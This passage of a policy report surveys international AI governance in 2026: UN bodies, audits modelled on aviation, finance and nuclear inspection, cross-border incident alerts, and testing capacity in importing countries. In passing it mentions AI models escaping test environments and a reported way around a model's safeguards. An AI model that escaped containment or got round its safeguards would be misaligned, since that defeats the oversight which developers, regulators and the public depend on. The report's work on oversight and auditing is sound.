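| UN scientific panel | Shared evidence | 40 experts serving as individuals | The UN's existing budget and voluntary contributions | Cannot demand data from companies |
| Global Dialogue | Discussion among all countries | UN member states, with companies and civil society taking part | As above | Cannot make rules |
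| NAAIMES (the network of AI institutes) | Common test methods | Nine countries and the European Union | Each member funds its own institute | No power over developers; China is not a member |
| OECD | Company disclosure | 38 mostly rich countries | Member governments | Does not verify what companies report |
| ISO and IEC | Technical and audit standards | National standards bodies | Membership fees and sales of standards | Slow; they do not audit anyone |
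| ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency | Technical standards, especially for networks | 194 countries, plus companies and universities | Members' contributions | Countries choose whether to adopt its standards |

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Panel's experts summarise research for governments every year, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate science. They don't prescribe policies, and their remit excludes military AI. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

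In July the Panel published a preliminary report that warned of harm to users' mental health, destructive uses of AI and difficulty controlling the technology, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). It has since published a brief on countries' capacity to test AI themselves. The Panel could help auditors most by ranking risks and assessing how well different kinds of test predict harm. But it cannot see unpublished work, and most AI research happens inside companies. Public summaries of audits would give it better evidence.

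The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Finlay, who helped to lead its talks on safety, counts 170 participating countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of them had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). No other AI forum includes nearly as many countries. The drawback of including so many is that the meeting ended in a summary by its chairs, which no government has to follow.

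The Dialogue's next session is due in New York in May 2027. Finlay and her co-author want a formal channel to bring the Panel's evidence into the Dialogue before then, because scientists and diplomats work separately. They also want a trust fund, like the IPCC's, to pay for poorer participants to attend. Without these modest changes, the Dialogue could become a yearly exchange of speeches.

### Test methods, company reports and standards

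NAAIMES has done more practical work than the UN bodies, through its joint tests and its guidance on automated evaluations. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, its founders agreed that the institutes would also share information about models' risks and monitor safety incidents, but the network's published work has concentrated on methods, which members can discuss without revealing secrets. The network is not based on a treaty, so any member can stop contributing, and a developer can refuse to give it a model. Only one of its ten members is from Africa, and none is from Latin America.

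The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects reports from AI companies. In 2023 the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report how they follow it through a standard questionnaire on matters such as risk assessment, security and incident handling. The OECD publishes the answers, and its first analysis, in September 2025, covered 20 organisations. Buyers can compare developers' answers to the same question, and auditors can treat each answer as a claim to check. However, the companies decide what to include. The OECD could easily improve the reports by stating beside each answer whether an outside auditor had confirmed it.

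ISO and IEC are the obvious organisations to publish audit standards, since they already publish standards for AI management systems and for the bodies that certify them. The ITU has less experience of auditing, but governments hold the votes there, and it has long helped poorer countries take part in setting standards. All three organisations include China and the United States, which makes them useful for settling technical terms and procedures. However, a standard written by consensus is unlikely to set a limit that either country's developers would fail to meet.

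In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. It would help countries to cooperate on developing AI and to align their rules. It could bring in Chinese developers and institutes that the existing network leaves out. But an organisation that relied on China for its money and premises would face the same doubts about its independence as one that relied on the United States. Other governments could judge it partly by whether it let outsiders examine Chinese models and publish the faults they found.

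### What leaders called for in late 2026

At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That month, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders or ministers from 18 other countries, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, also signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) later put the total at 21 countries.

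The leaders who signed want companies to test models before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution could do more than the UN's Panel or Dialogue, neither of which could call an emergency meeting if a developer built a dangerous model. However, neither the American nor the Chinese government was among the original signatories.

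French President Emmanuel Macron followed on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository, and sharing information on serious incidents. The text, available in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), gives NAAIMES a role in making results more comparable. A common format would help auditors even without common pass marks, because they could see exactly which tests another team had run.

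The list of signatories has grown. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies on the first day, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Dutch government's list has nine companies and nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The American treasury secretary joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign at the time. Neither did China, Google or Meta, although the heads of Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier.

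None of the Paris commitments has a deadline. Developers have to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories set no common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. That would make the declaration enforceable, but governments would first have to turn its vague parts into rules specific enough to tell whether a company has broken them.

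Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked countries to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica reports a more modest version of the request, that member states should "begin discussions". He wants the framework to include:

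- shared safety measures and clear standards
- common approaches to testing
- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put the framework into practice.

Governments did not agree to any of this in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also urged support for keeping frontier models under human control. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres was still asking the Security Council the next day to work towards a framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will take over a one-year timetable that no government has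 promised to keep.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers of AI to have the right to cut off a model in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. A small country could write this into its next contract. But it wouldn't stop an AI agent abroad from attacking a Barbadian bank, and a small country may have to buy jointly with its neighbours before a developer accepts the condition.

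### How ICAO audits governments

The International Civil Aviation Organisation (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, is an example of how an international organisation could check regulators. It audits the governments responsible for overseeing airlines, not the airlines themselves, and every member has had to take part since 1999.

ICAO's auditors use several hundred standard questions on matters such as aviation law, pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. The government first answers the questions and supplies evidence. ICAO then decides when to visit and what to examine. On a visit, auditors may read inspectors' training records, interview officials and open files to see whether the regulator followed up the faults it found. They mark each answer satisfactory or not, and the government submits a plan to correct the failures. ICAO publishes a score:

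effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country with 560 satisfactory answers to 700 questions would score 80%. The world average has been a little under 70% in recent years.

An average can hide a dangerous gap, so ICAO also issues a warning, called a significant safety concern, when a regulator lets airlines or others operate without meeting minimum requirements. It published one about Thailand in June 2015, after auditors found problems with how the country certified airlines. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand reorganised its regulator and recertified its international airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. ICAO had no power to ground Thai aircraft, but its findings mattered because other countries acted on them.

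An AI version might check whether a regulator can obtain an auditor's full report, has staff who can understand it, and makes developers fix faults. A regulator relying on the Illinois Act would score lower on the first point, because state officials are entitled only to a redacted copy. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, proposes a body that would certify countries in this way. Member countries would refuse products made using AI from uncertified countries.

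The comparison with aviation is weakest on economic incentives and political leverage. Almost every country has airports and wants its aircraft to land abroad, so almost all gain from joining ICAO. Only a few countries host frontier AI developers, and the most important of those countries could refuse an audit without losing much. It is also easier for a country to turn away an aircraft than to block a model that people can download or use over the internet. ICAO also had decades of detailed standards to audit against, which AI regulators lack.

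A high score doesn't guarantee effective oversight either. The United States scored around 90% in its 2007 audit, and its regulator later approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Auditors can use the questions to establish that a regulator has trained staff and written procedures, but not that it will spot a fault in a new design. An AI body would therefore need to check a sample of actual audits as well as the arrangements for them.

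### Peer pressure: the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) influences countries without a treaty. The G7 founded it in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it has 40 members. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards through regional groups.

In a Financial Action Task Force (FATF) review, officials from several countries examine another country's laws, visit it for about two weeks, and interview regulators, police and banks. They grade whether the country has adopted each of 40 recommendations and whether its system achieves 11 practical results, such as depriving criminals of their money. FATF's members discuss the draft before FATF publishes it.

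FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", with an action plan and regular checks. It listed Pakistan in 2018 and removed it in 2022, after the country completed 34 actions. Listing hurts a country because banks and investors treat it as riskier. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Listing also harms people who had no part in the failure.

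By FATF's own count in 2022, countries had satisfactorily put 76% of its recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012, but their practical results were much weaker. This gap is visible because FATF grades laws and results separately, an approach that would suit AI well. New York City, for example, would have scored highly for requiring audits of hiring tools but badly for the law's results.

An AI list would need someone to impose consequences on listed countries, as banks do with FATF's list. Insurers could charge more for models from a listed country, or public buyers could demand extra tests, but neither is required to yet. A list could also omit the countries that matter most. In 2016 FATF's reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, yet FATF has never grey-listed it. Reviewers of frontier AI would have to be willing to criticise the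 United States or China in public, and both governments would want a say in the draft.

Peer review could still start without them. The countries behind the Paris Call could examine one another's AI institutes and incident procedures, and publish the grades. They would learn whether their review questions work before asking a more powerful country to answer them.

### Sharing incidents and near misses

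Governments have begun to require incident reports, but these mostly go to the government that requires them. Illinois sets a 72-hour deadline, and the EU's Code of Practice gives developers between two and 15 days to report a serious incident to the AI Office, depending on the harm. Officials who receive such a report have no standing international channel built for AI to warn every country that uses the same model.

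The OECD has done some of the groundwork. It tracks AI incidents through news coverage, and in February 2025 it proposed a common reporting format with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. It also distinguishes incidents, which cause harm, from hazards, which could plausibly have led to an incident, so officials have a category for near misses. But news coverage is a poor way to find near misses, because a company that stops a model from escaping its test environment has little reason to tell the press. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share warnings with each other, but this does not help companies or hospitals outside the group.

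The United States and China took a small step at their September summit by setting up a channel for talks on AI, with another exchange planned for November, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, lists an "incident line" for AI emergencies among the results. But Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that the two governments only agreed to discuss a way to notify each other. García Herrero points out that the rest of the world is not part of these talks, so even a working line would leave other countries dependent on what the two governments chose to share.

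Aviation has a better system for reporting near misses. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and other staff in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Staff at AI companies could have a similar system, provided that a company couldn't use it to hide a fault it had already decided not to fix.

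A cross-border system for AI could work in stages:

1. The developer sends its national contact point a short alert within a day or so, naming the model and the suspected weakness, and saying whether the danger continues.
2. The contact point warns the countries and companies at risk. Cybersecurity teams already label such messages by colour to show how widely the recipient may share them.
3. Victims can send alerts too, and the contact points compare them. A victim's record of a strange attack might match a developer's record of an escaped model.
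4. Investigators later publish an account of the cause, without trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.

Reporting quickly can conflict with reporting completely, because a developer may not know the cause of an incident on the first day. A mistaken alert could also damage the developer's business. Contact points would also need to sort reports by urgency, because forwarding all of the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation in September 2026 would have made the few that mattered hard to find.

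NAAIMES's members could serve as the first contact points, since their institutes have technical staff and already work together. The network would have to admit more countries or name a contact for those outside it. The Paris Call's signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and a trial using last summer's incidents would be a quick way to find out.

### One agency or several linked bodies?

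In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues describe four institutions that could divide the work:

- **A Commission on Frontier AI** would build scientific consensus on risks and opportunities.
- **An Advanced AI Governance Organisation** would set standards, help countries to adopt them and possibly monitor compliance.
- **A Frontier AI Collaborative** would develop advanced AI, or buy access to it, for countries that lack it.
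- **An AI Safety Project** would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need to study safety.

The UN's Panel now resembles the first of these, though it has no special access to companies. None of the others exists in anything like the proposed form. Ho and colleagues recognise that a governance organisation would struggle to keep pace with AI and to persuade countries to join.

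A single agency could still combine several of these functions. Cihon, Maas and Kemp weighed the advantages and disadvantages of centralisation in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). One strong body has more political weight than several weak ones, and a small country can afford to send experts to one set of meetings more easily than to six. Companies also can't turn to a friendlier forum. On the other hand, governments take years to negotiate such a body and find it hard to change afterwards. They may have to weaken its rules to attract many members, and if they get the design wrong, no other body is there to take over.

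Later proposals have mostly favoured linked bodies. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory group on AI considered an agency and decided not to recommend one yet, though it thought governments might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. Klein and Patrick (2024) argue in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern AI* that overlapping institutions are more realistic than a single one, because AI raises too many different problems and countries' interests differ too much.

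The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for the agency that the advisory group put off, but they don't make it any quicker to build. Comparisons with the International Atomic Energy Agency also assume that powerful countries would let inspectors in. Linked bodies can start with whichever governments are willing, but someone has to prevent duplication and fill the gaps. The clearest gaps are peer review of regulators and a channel for incident alerts, each of which would need a small permanent staff.

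The secretariat of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works from the OECD's headquarters, but FATF's membership is separate, so China could join it in 2007 without joining the OECD. A review group for AI could likewise use an existing organisation's offices and staff, and still admit countries that would never join that organisation.

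## Why do countries resist outside inspection of their AI companies?

An inspector who sees enough of an AI model to judge it may also learn how to copy it, attack someone with it or argue for keeping it off the market. Governments can therefore have reasons to turn away even inspectors they trust. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the AI Security Institute of Britain, one of America's closest allies. The White House relented within three weeks, but a government that relies on foreign audits now has to plan for such refusals.

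### What governments and companies fear

Developers worry about theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts to list seven ways outside testing could go wrong. Someone could steal the model, rebuild its abilities from what they learn about it, or tamper with it. A tester could leak a way round its safeguards, expose data by accident, lose a password or keep access after the project ends. The paper, which Google supported, recommends giving each evaluator only the access the test needs, for a limited time, rather than keeping evaluators out. An auditor checking whether staff follow a release procedure doesn't need the model's weights.

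Military and intelligence uses are harder to deal with. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is most useful to an attacker before anyone has repaired them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the new models. OpenAI has a contract to supply AI for classified American systems, and few governments would let foreigners examine how their armed forces use a model. Auditors can examine the version that companies and hospitals buy, and leave military and intelligence uses to inspectors with the host country's security clearance. The audit report should list what it excludes, because a developer could otherwise avoid an awkward question by calling the subject military.

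Leaders also fear that inspection will let a rival catch up. In May 2026 President Trump put off signing an order on AI testing because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. The fear is reasonable if only one side waits. A developer three months ahead that delays each release by 30 days for an audit loses a third of its lead, unless its rival waits 30 days too. Auditors can also do much of their work while the developer is still training the model, so only the final tests delay the release.

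Distrust of the auditor's government is a separate problem that secure computers do not solve. Hurel and colleagues note that since 2025 the American testing institute has had the job of looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. A Chinese developer could reasonably doubt that the institute would be neutral. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* explains that a British-led network of testers could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad if Washington sees its AI lead as a security asset. Mixed teams from several countries would help, as would a rule that lets the host reject individual inspectors without refusing inspection altogether.

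Finally, inspection can conflict with laws on data and disclosure. A foreign auditor might ask for a month of chat logs to find out how often a safeguard fails, but EU law restricts sending Europeans' personal data abroad. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval, and American rules from 2025 limit bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to China and several other countries. The auditor can avoid much of this by running the analysis on the developer's computers and taking away only the failure rate. State secrecy laws and export controls are harder to work around, and usually require an agreement between governments.

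### How the American government tightened its hold

The order that Trump eventually signed on 2 June appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose, receive it. The order says that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing.

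Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further, sending Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the restriction also covered cyber defenders from partner countries.

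The US government had apparently heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the method found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's staff and American, British and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. Customers still lost access overnight, which weakens one commercial reason for inviting auditors in.

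The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 controls on 26 June, and withdrew the controls on both models four days later after a review with Anthropic. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that developers who saw this can hardly treat later requests as voluntary. The think tank opposes Trump on many issues but accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to set the conditions and courts to review each decision.

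Britain's access then became uncertain. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American bodies had access, according to a Financial Times report described by The Next Web. That month, the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks. Later in September, the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models until American officials had tested them. A senior official defended the request by telling Politico that "they're American companies" (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

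By 12 October the White House had reversed the request, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He was "very confident" that testing would continue, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Miles Brundage called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". He thinks UK AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, so excluding it could also hurt the United States by leaving faults undiscovered.

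A foreign auditor therefore needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the US government's tolerance. The June letter treated remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown calls this new, because official opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. If the government took this position again, an auditor in Nairobi might need a licence to send a single test question, and so might a Canadian on a temporary visa who works for an auditor in California. Audit contracts should specify what happens if a licence is late or refused. A paper described by the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would give Britain more assurance than its minister's confidence does, though a future US president could still withdraw from it.

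### What China says

The Chinese government presents itself as a supporter of international rules and an opponent of American restrictions. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI and "placing one's own security above that of other countries", according to PBS. That month, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described cybersecurity as a matter of every country's sovereignty, security and development in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026). The ministry's announcement of the paper, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), presents respect for "digital sovereignty" as an important new principle.

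Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, applied these ideas to AI in the Security Council on 24 November. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology, and opposed using a technological advantage to interfere in other countries' affairs. Xinhua's longer Chinese account, *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026), adds that he called for AI to stay under human control at all times, and for governance frameworks and standards with broad international support.

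None of this commits China to admitting foreign inspectors, and a government could use digital sovereignty as a reason to refuse them. Still, China would probably more readily accept a protocol negotiated at the UN, where it has a say, than one written in Washington. Outsiders such as METR can already test downloadable Chinese models without asking, but they need permission to learn how the developers train those models and what they keep for internal use.

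### The dispute over Chinese audit firms

American inspectors have overcome similar objections in accounting. The PCAOB, the American board that inspects the auditors of listed companies, is also responsible for foreign audit firms, but China kept it out of the mainland, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Chinese companies could still raise money from American investors, who had to trust auditors that no American inspector had checked. A 2013 agreement to share documents for investigations did not lead to regular inspections.

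In 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin admitted that it had invented about $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which barred a company's shares from American exchanges if the PCAOB could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk of removal, according to Rappler (2023).

The PCAOB and Chinese regulators signed an agreement in August 2022. By the PCAOB's account, it alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its staff would see complete audit papers and could interview everyone involved. Inspectors could view but not copy certain sensitive information, such as personal data. Chinese regulators instead stressed that documents would pass through them and that they would take part in the interviews. Each government could therefore tell its public that it had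 protected its main interest.

More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn examining eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and four by PwC in Hong Kong. These included audits of large state-owned companies and others in sensitive industries that China had previously put off limits. The PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four by PwC, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their conclusions. The deficiencies do not show that the companies' accounts were false. Eight audits are too few to give a reliable rate, and the PCAOB said it usually finds many faults when it first inspects a country. But investors had relied on these firms for years without knowing how weak some of their work was.

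The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American money and had a deadline. Congress later cut that deadline from three years to two, so the threat remains if China blocks access again. But a regulator that puts pressure on a company may drive it away before seeing its records. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

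The EU could make a similar threat to AI developers, since it is a large market and its law already lets the European Commission demand access to a model. A small country has much less leverage. Even the EU would struggle if the American government forbade a developer to comply, because enforcing the threat would cut Europe's own hospitals and businesses off from the developer's AI.

### What nuclear inspectors may see, and what they missed

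The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected far more sensitive sites for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept its checks, known as safeguards, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. A country declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants. Inspectors then read the records, count and weigh the material, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. At the end of each period they calculate how much is missing:

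material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 20 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 89 kg, 1 kg is missing. Inspectors compare the missing amount with normal measurement error and with the amount needed for a bomb, which the IAEA puts at about 8 kg of plutonium.

This method can only detect when declared material goes missing. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and accounted for the declared material there. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not been entitled to visit routinely. The IAEA could in theory demand a special inspection elsewhere, but had never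 used this power to search an undeclared site.

Governments then changed the rules. In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that it could demand access to undeclared sites. A year later it asked to see two in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, which over 140 countries have since brought into force. Those countries must declare much more, including research without nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already at the site. They can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of undeclared work, and they also use satellite images and information from other governments.

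Under the Protocol's "managed access" rules, a host may cover equipment, switch off screens, put papers away or choose the inspectors' route through a building to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that would help someone build a weapon. But the inspectors must still be able to check what they came to check. If they cannot enter a room, for example, the host might let them take samples at the door. If AI audits used the same rule, a developer could hide its training methods but would have to give auditors another way to check whether an undeclared model was running.

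As a precedent for AI, nuclear inspection is weakest in the United States and China, where AI inspection is most needed. Both are nuclear-armed states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The Additional Protocol is also voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. The IAEA's record shows that countries will accept intrusive inspection when they want something in return, but the agency has never had to inspect the weapons programmes of the most powerful countries.

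### Why AI is harder to count than uranium

An inspector can notice when someone takes plutonium from a store because less is left. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, and the copy gives off no radiation. A model can also become more dangerous within minutes if someone changes its safeguards or tools, whereas plutonium stays the same whoever owns it.

Computer chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, because inspectors can count them. A large data centre is also hard to hide because it needs so much power and cooling. But counting chips does not reveal what they are calculating, and small gaps in the records can hide a lot of computing. A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If its records explain 95% of them, 3.6 million are unaccounted for. Meta reported that training the smallest Llama 3.1 model took about 1.5 million chip-hours,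 so the developer could train two such models in secret. The largest took about 31 million, which would be much harder to hide, so chip records are better evidence about large training runs than about small ones.

### How to check without seeing everything

Auditors can already use secure rooms. An auditor works on the developer's premises, on a monitored computer without an internet connection, and takes out only notes that both sides have cleared. Britain used a similar arrangement for the Chinese company Huawei, whose equipment was in British phone networks. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearance examined its software. A board led by Britain's cybersecurity agency supervised the work, and in 2019 it reported serious faults and said it could give only limited assurance. The centre also struggled to confirm that the code it had examined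 was the code running in the networks. An AI auditor in a secure room would have the same difficulty confirming that the model examined is the one in use. The developer could also still block the auditor through its control over what is brought into the room.

Sealed computation could keep secrets from both sides. It would work in four steps:

1. The developer encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts the test questions.
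2. A special chip produces a signed record of the program it is about to run.
3. Both sides check the record, then release their keys to the chip.
4. The chip runs the test in protected memory and releases only the agreed result, such as the failure rate.

Some AI chips have offered protected memory since 2023, so companies could soon try using it for inspections of commercial models. It is not yet secure enough for inspections between rival states. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat widely used protections of this kind with equipment costing under $1,000, and a developer has physical access to its own data centre. Both sides could reduce the risk by putting the computer in a neutral place under joint guard. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, would remove the need to trust the chip, but both it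 and zero-knowledge proofs are still far too slow for a frontier model.

National auditors working to a shared protocol could avoid many legal conflicts, because each country's secrets would stay with its own citizens. But they might protect their own companies. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, adopted an arrangement in 1991 that better guards against this. Their joint agency sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear sites, and the IAEA also checks both countries. For AI, foreign observers could choose tests for the national team to repeat and watch as it does so. Friendly countries could begin with automated tests, for which the network of AI safety institutes has already written guidance, though no shared protocol exists for examining a whole company.

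Auditors can write public and restricted versions of a report without new technology. The public version can give the audit's scope, conclusions and omissions, while regulators receive the evidence. The PCAOB, which regulates audit firms in the US, also uses the threat of publication to get firms to fix problems. It publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, but it publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm does not fix them within a year. An AI auditor could give a developer a similar deadline, shortened to days or weeks for a dangerous fault.

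## Can countries that import AI test it for themselves?

A health ministry in Nairobi can test a chatbot before buying it by asking it questions and having Kiswahili speakers judge the answers, though it has no right to inspect the developer's offices in San Francisco. An importing country could do a useful amount of this testing for about $1 million a year. Many countries lack the people and money for it, and a country that finds a fault may not have the power to get it fixed.

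### The assurance divide

The assurance divide is the gap between countries that can test and audit AI and those that cannot. In February 2026, the nonprofit Partnership on AI published Dias's brief *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, which draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia.

The clearest gap is in funding. India and Brazil send ChatGPT more visitors than any country except the United States, but their initial budgets for AI trust and safety were only about $2 million and $7 million. In 2025 the American, British, EU and Canadian safety institutes each received between $36.5 million and $82 million. The United States also has three-quarters of the world's clusters of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI.

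Skilled people are scarce too, and many leave for better pay abroad. Data laws can also make testing harder. Kenyan law and other countries' rules on storing data locally ruled out simple anonymisation for AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, so it had to use costly methods that leave personal data on local devices. Local demand is also weak. One interviewee said the companies paying for assurance were mainly those with foreign clients, who had to meet rules such as the EU AI Act.

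Twenty interviews can identify obstacles but can't show how common each one is, and some of the interviewees work for firms that sell assurance. Other evidence is consistent with the interviews, though. Global Issues reports that the World Bank counted 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

Dias recommends that each country start with a national assessment of AI risks, so that it tests for the dangers its own people face. It should then choose methods, build skills and computing power, set criteria, and cooperate with other countries. Where money is short, Dias would prioritise critical uses such as health care and finance, and checks on how organisations manage AI. Management checks are cheap, but a certificate for good management doesn't show whether a hospital's chatbot gives safe advice in Hausa. Testing a few critical products therefore seems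 a better first use of a small budget.

### Why an English result may not hold elsewhere

Models learn mostly from text, and the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* notes that the languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online. A model may therefore misread a dangerous request in one of these languages, or fail to apply the refusals it learned in English. Harms can also differ between countries. BBQ, a widely used test of bias, covers categories including race, religion and gender, but not caste. According to Dias, evaluators who adapted it for India had to check and rewrite the questions, translate them into seven languages, verify the translations and devise new measures before they could start testing.

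*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Kiswahili and isiZulu. The researchers used an AI model to write scenarios set in particular countries, and native speakers judged whether each was plausible and true to local life. For each scenario, the model wrote two harmless and two harmful requests. The researchers translated these by machine, and native speakers reviewed the translations. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then graded 2,500 answers from each chatbot. The table gives some of the average scores out of 100.

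| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Gap | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 | 69.0 |
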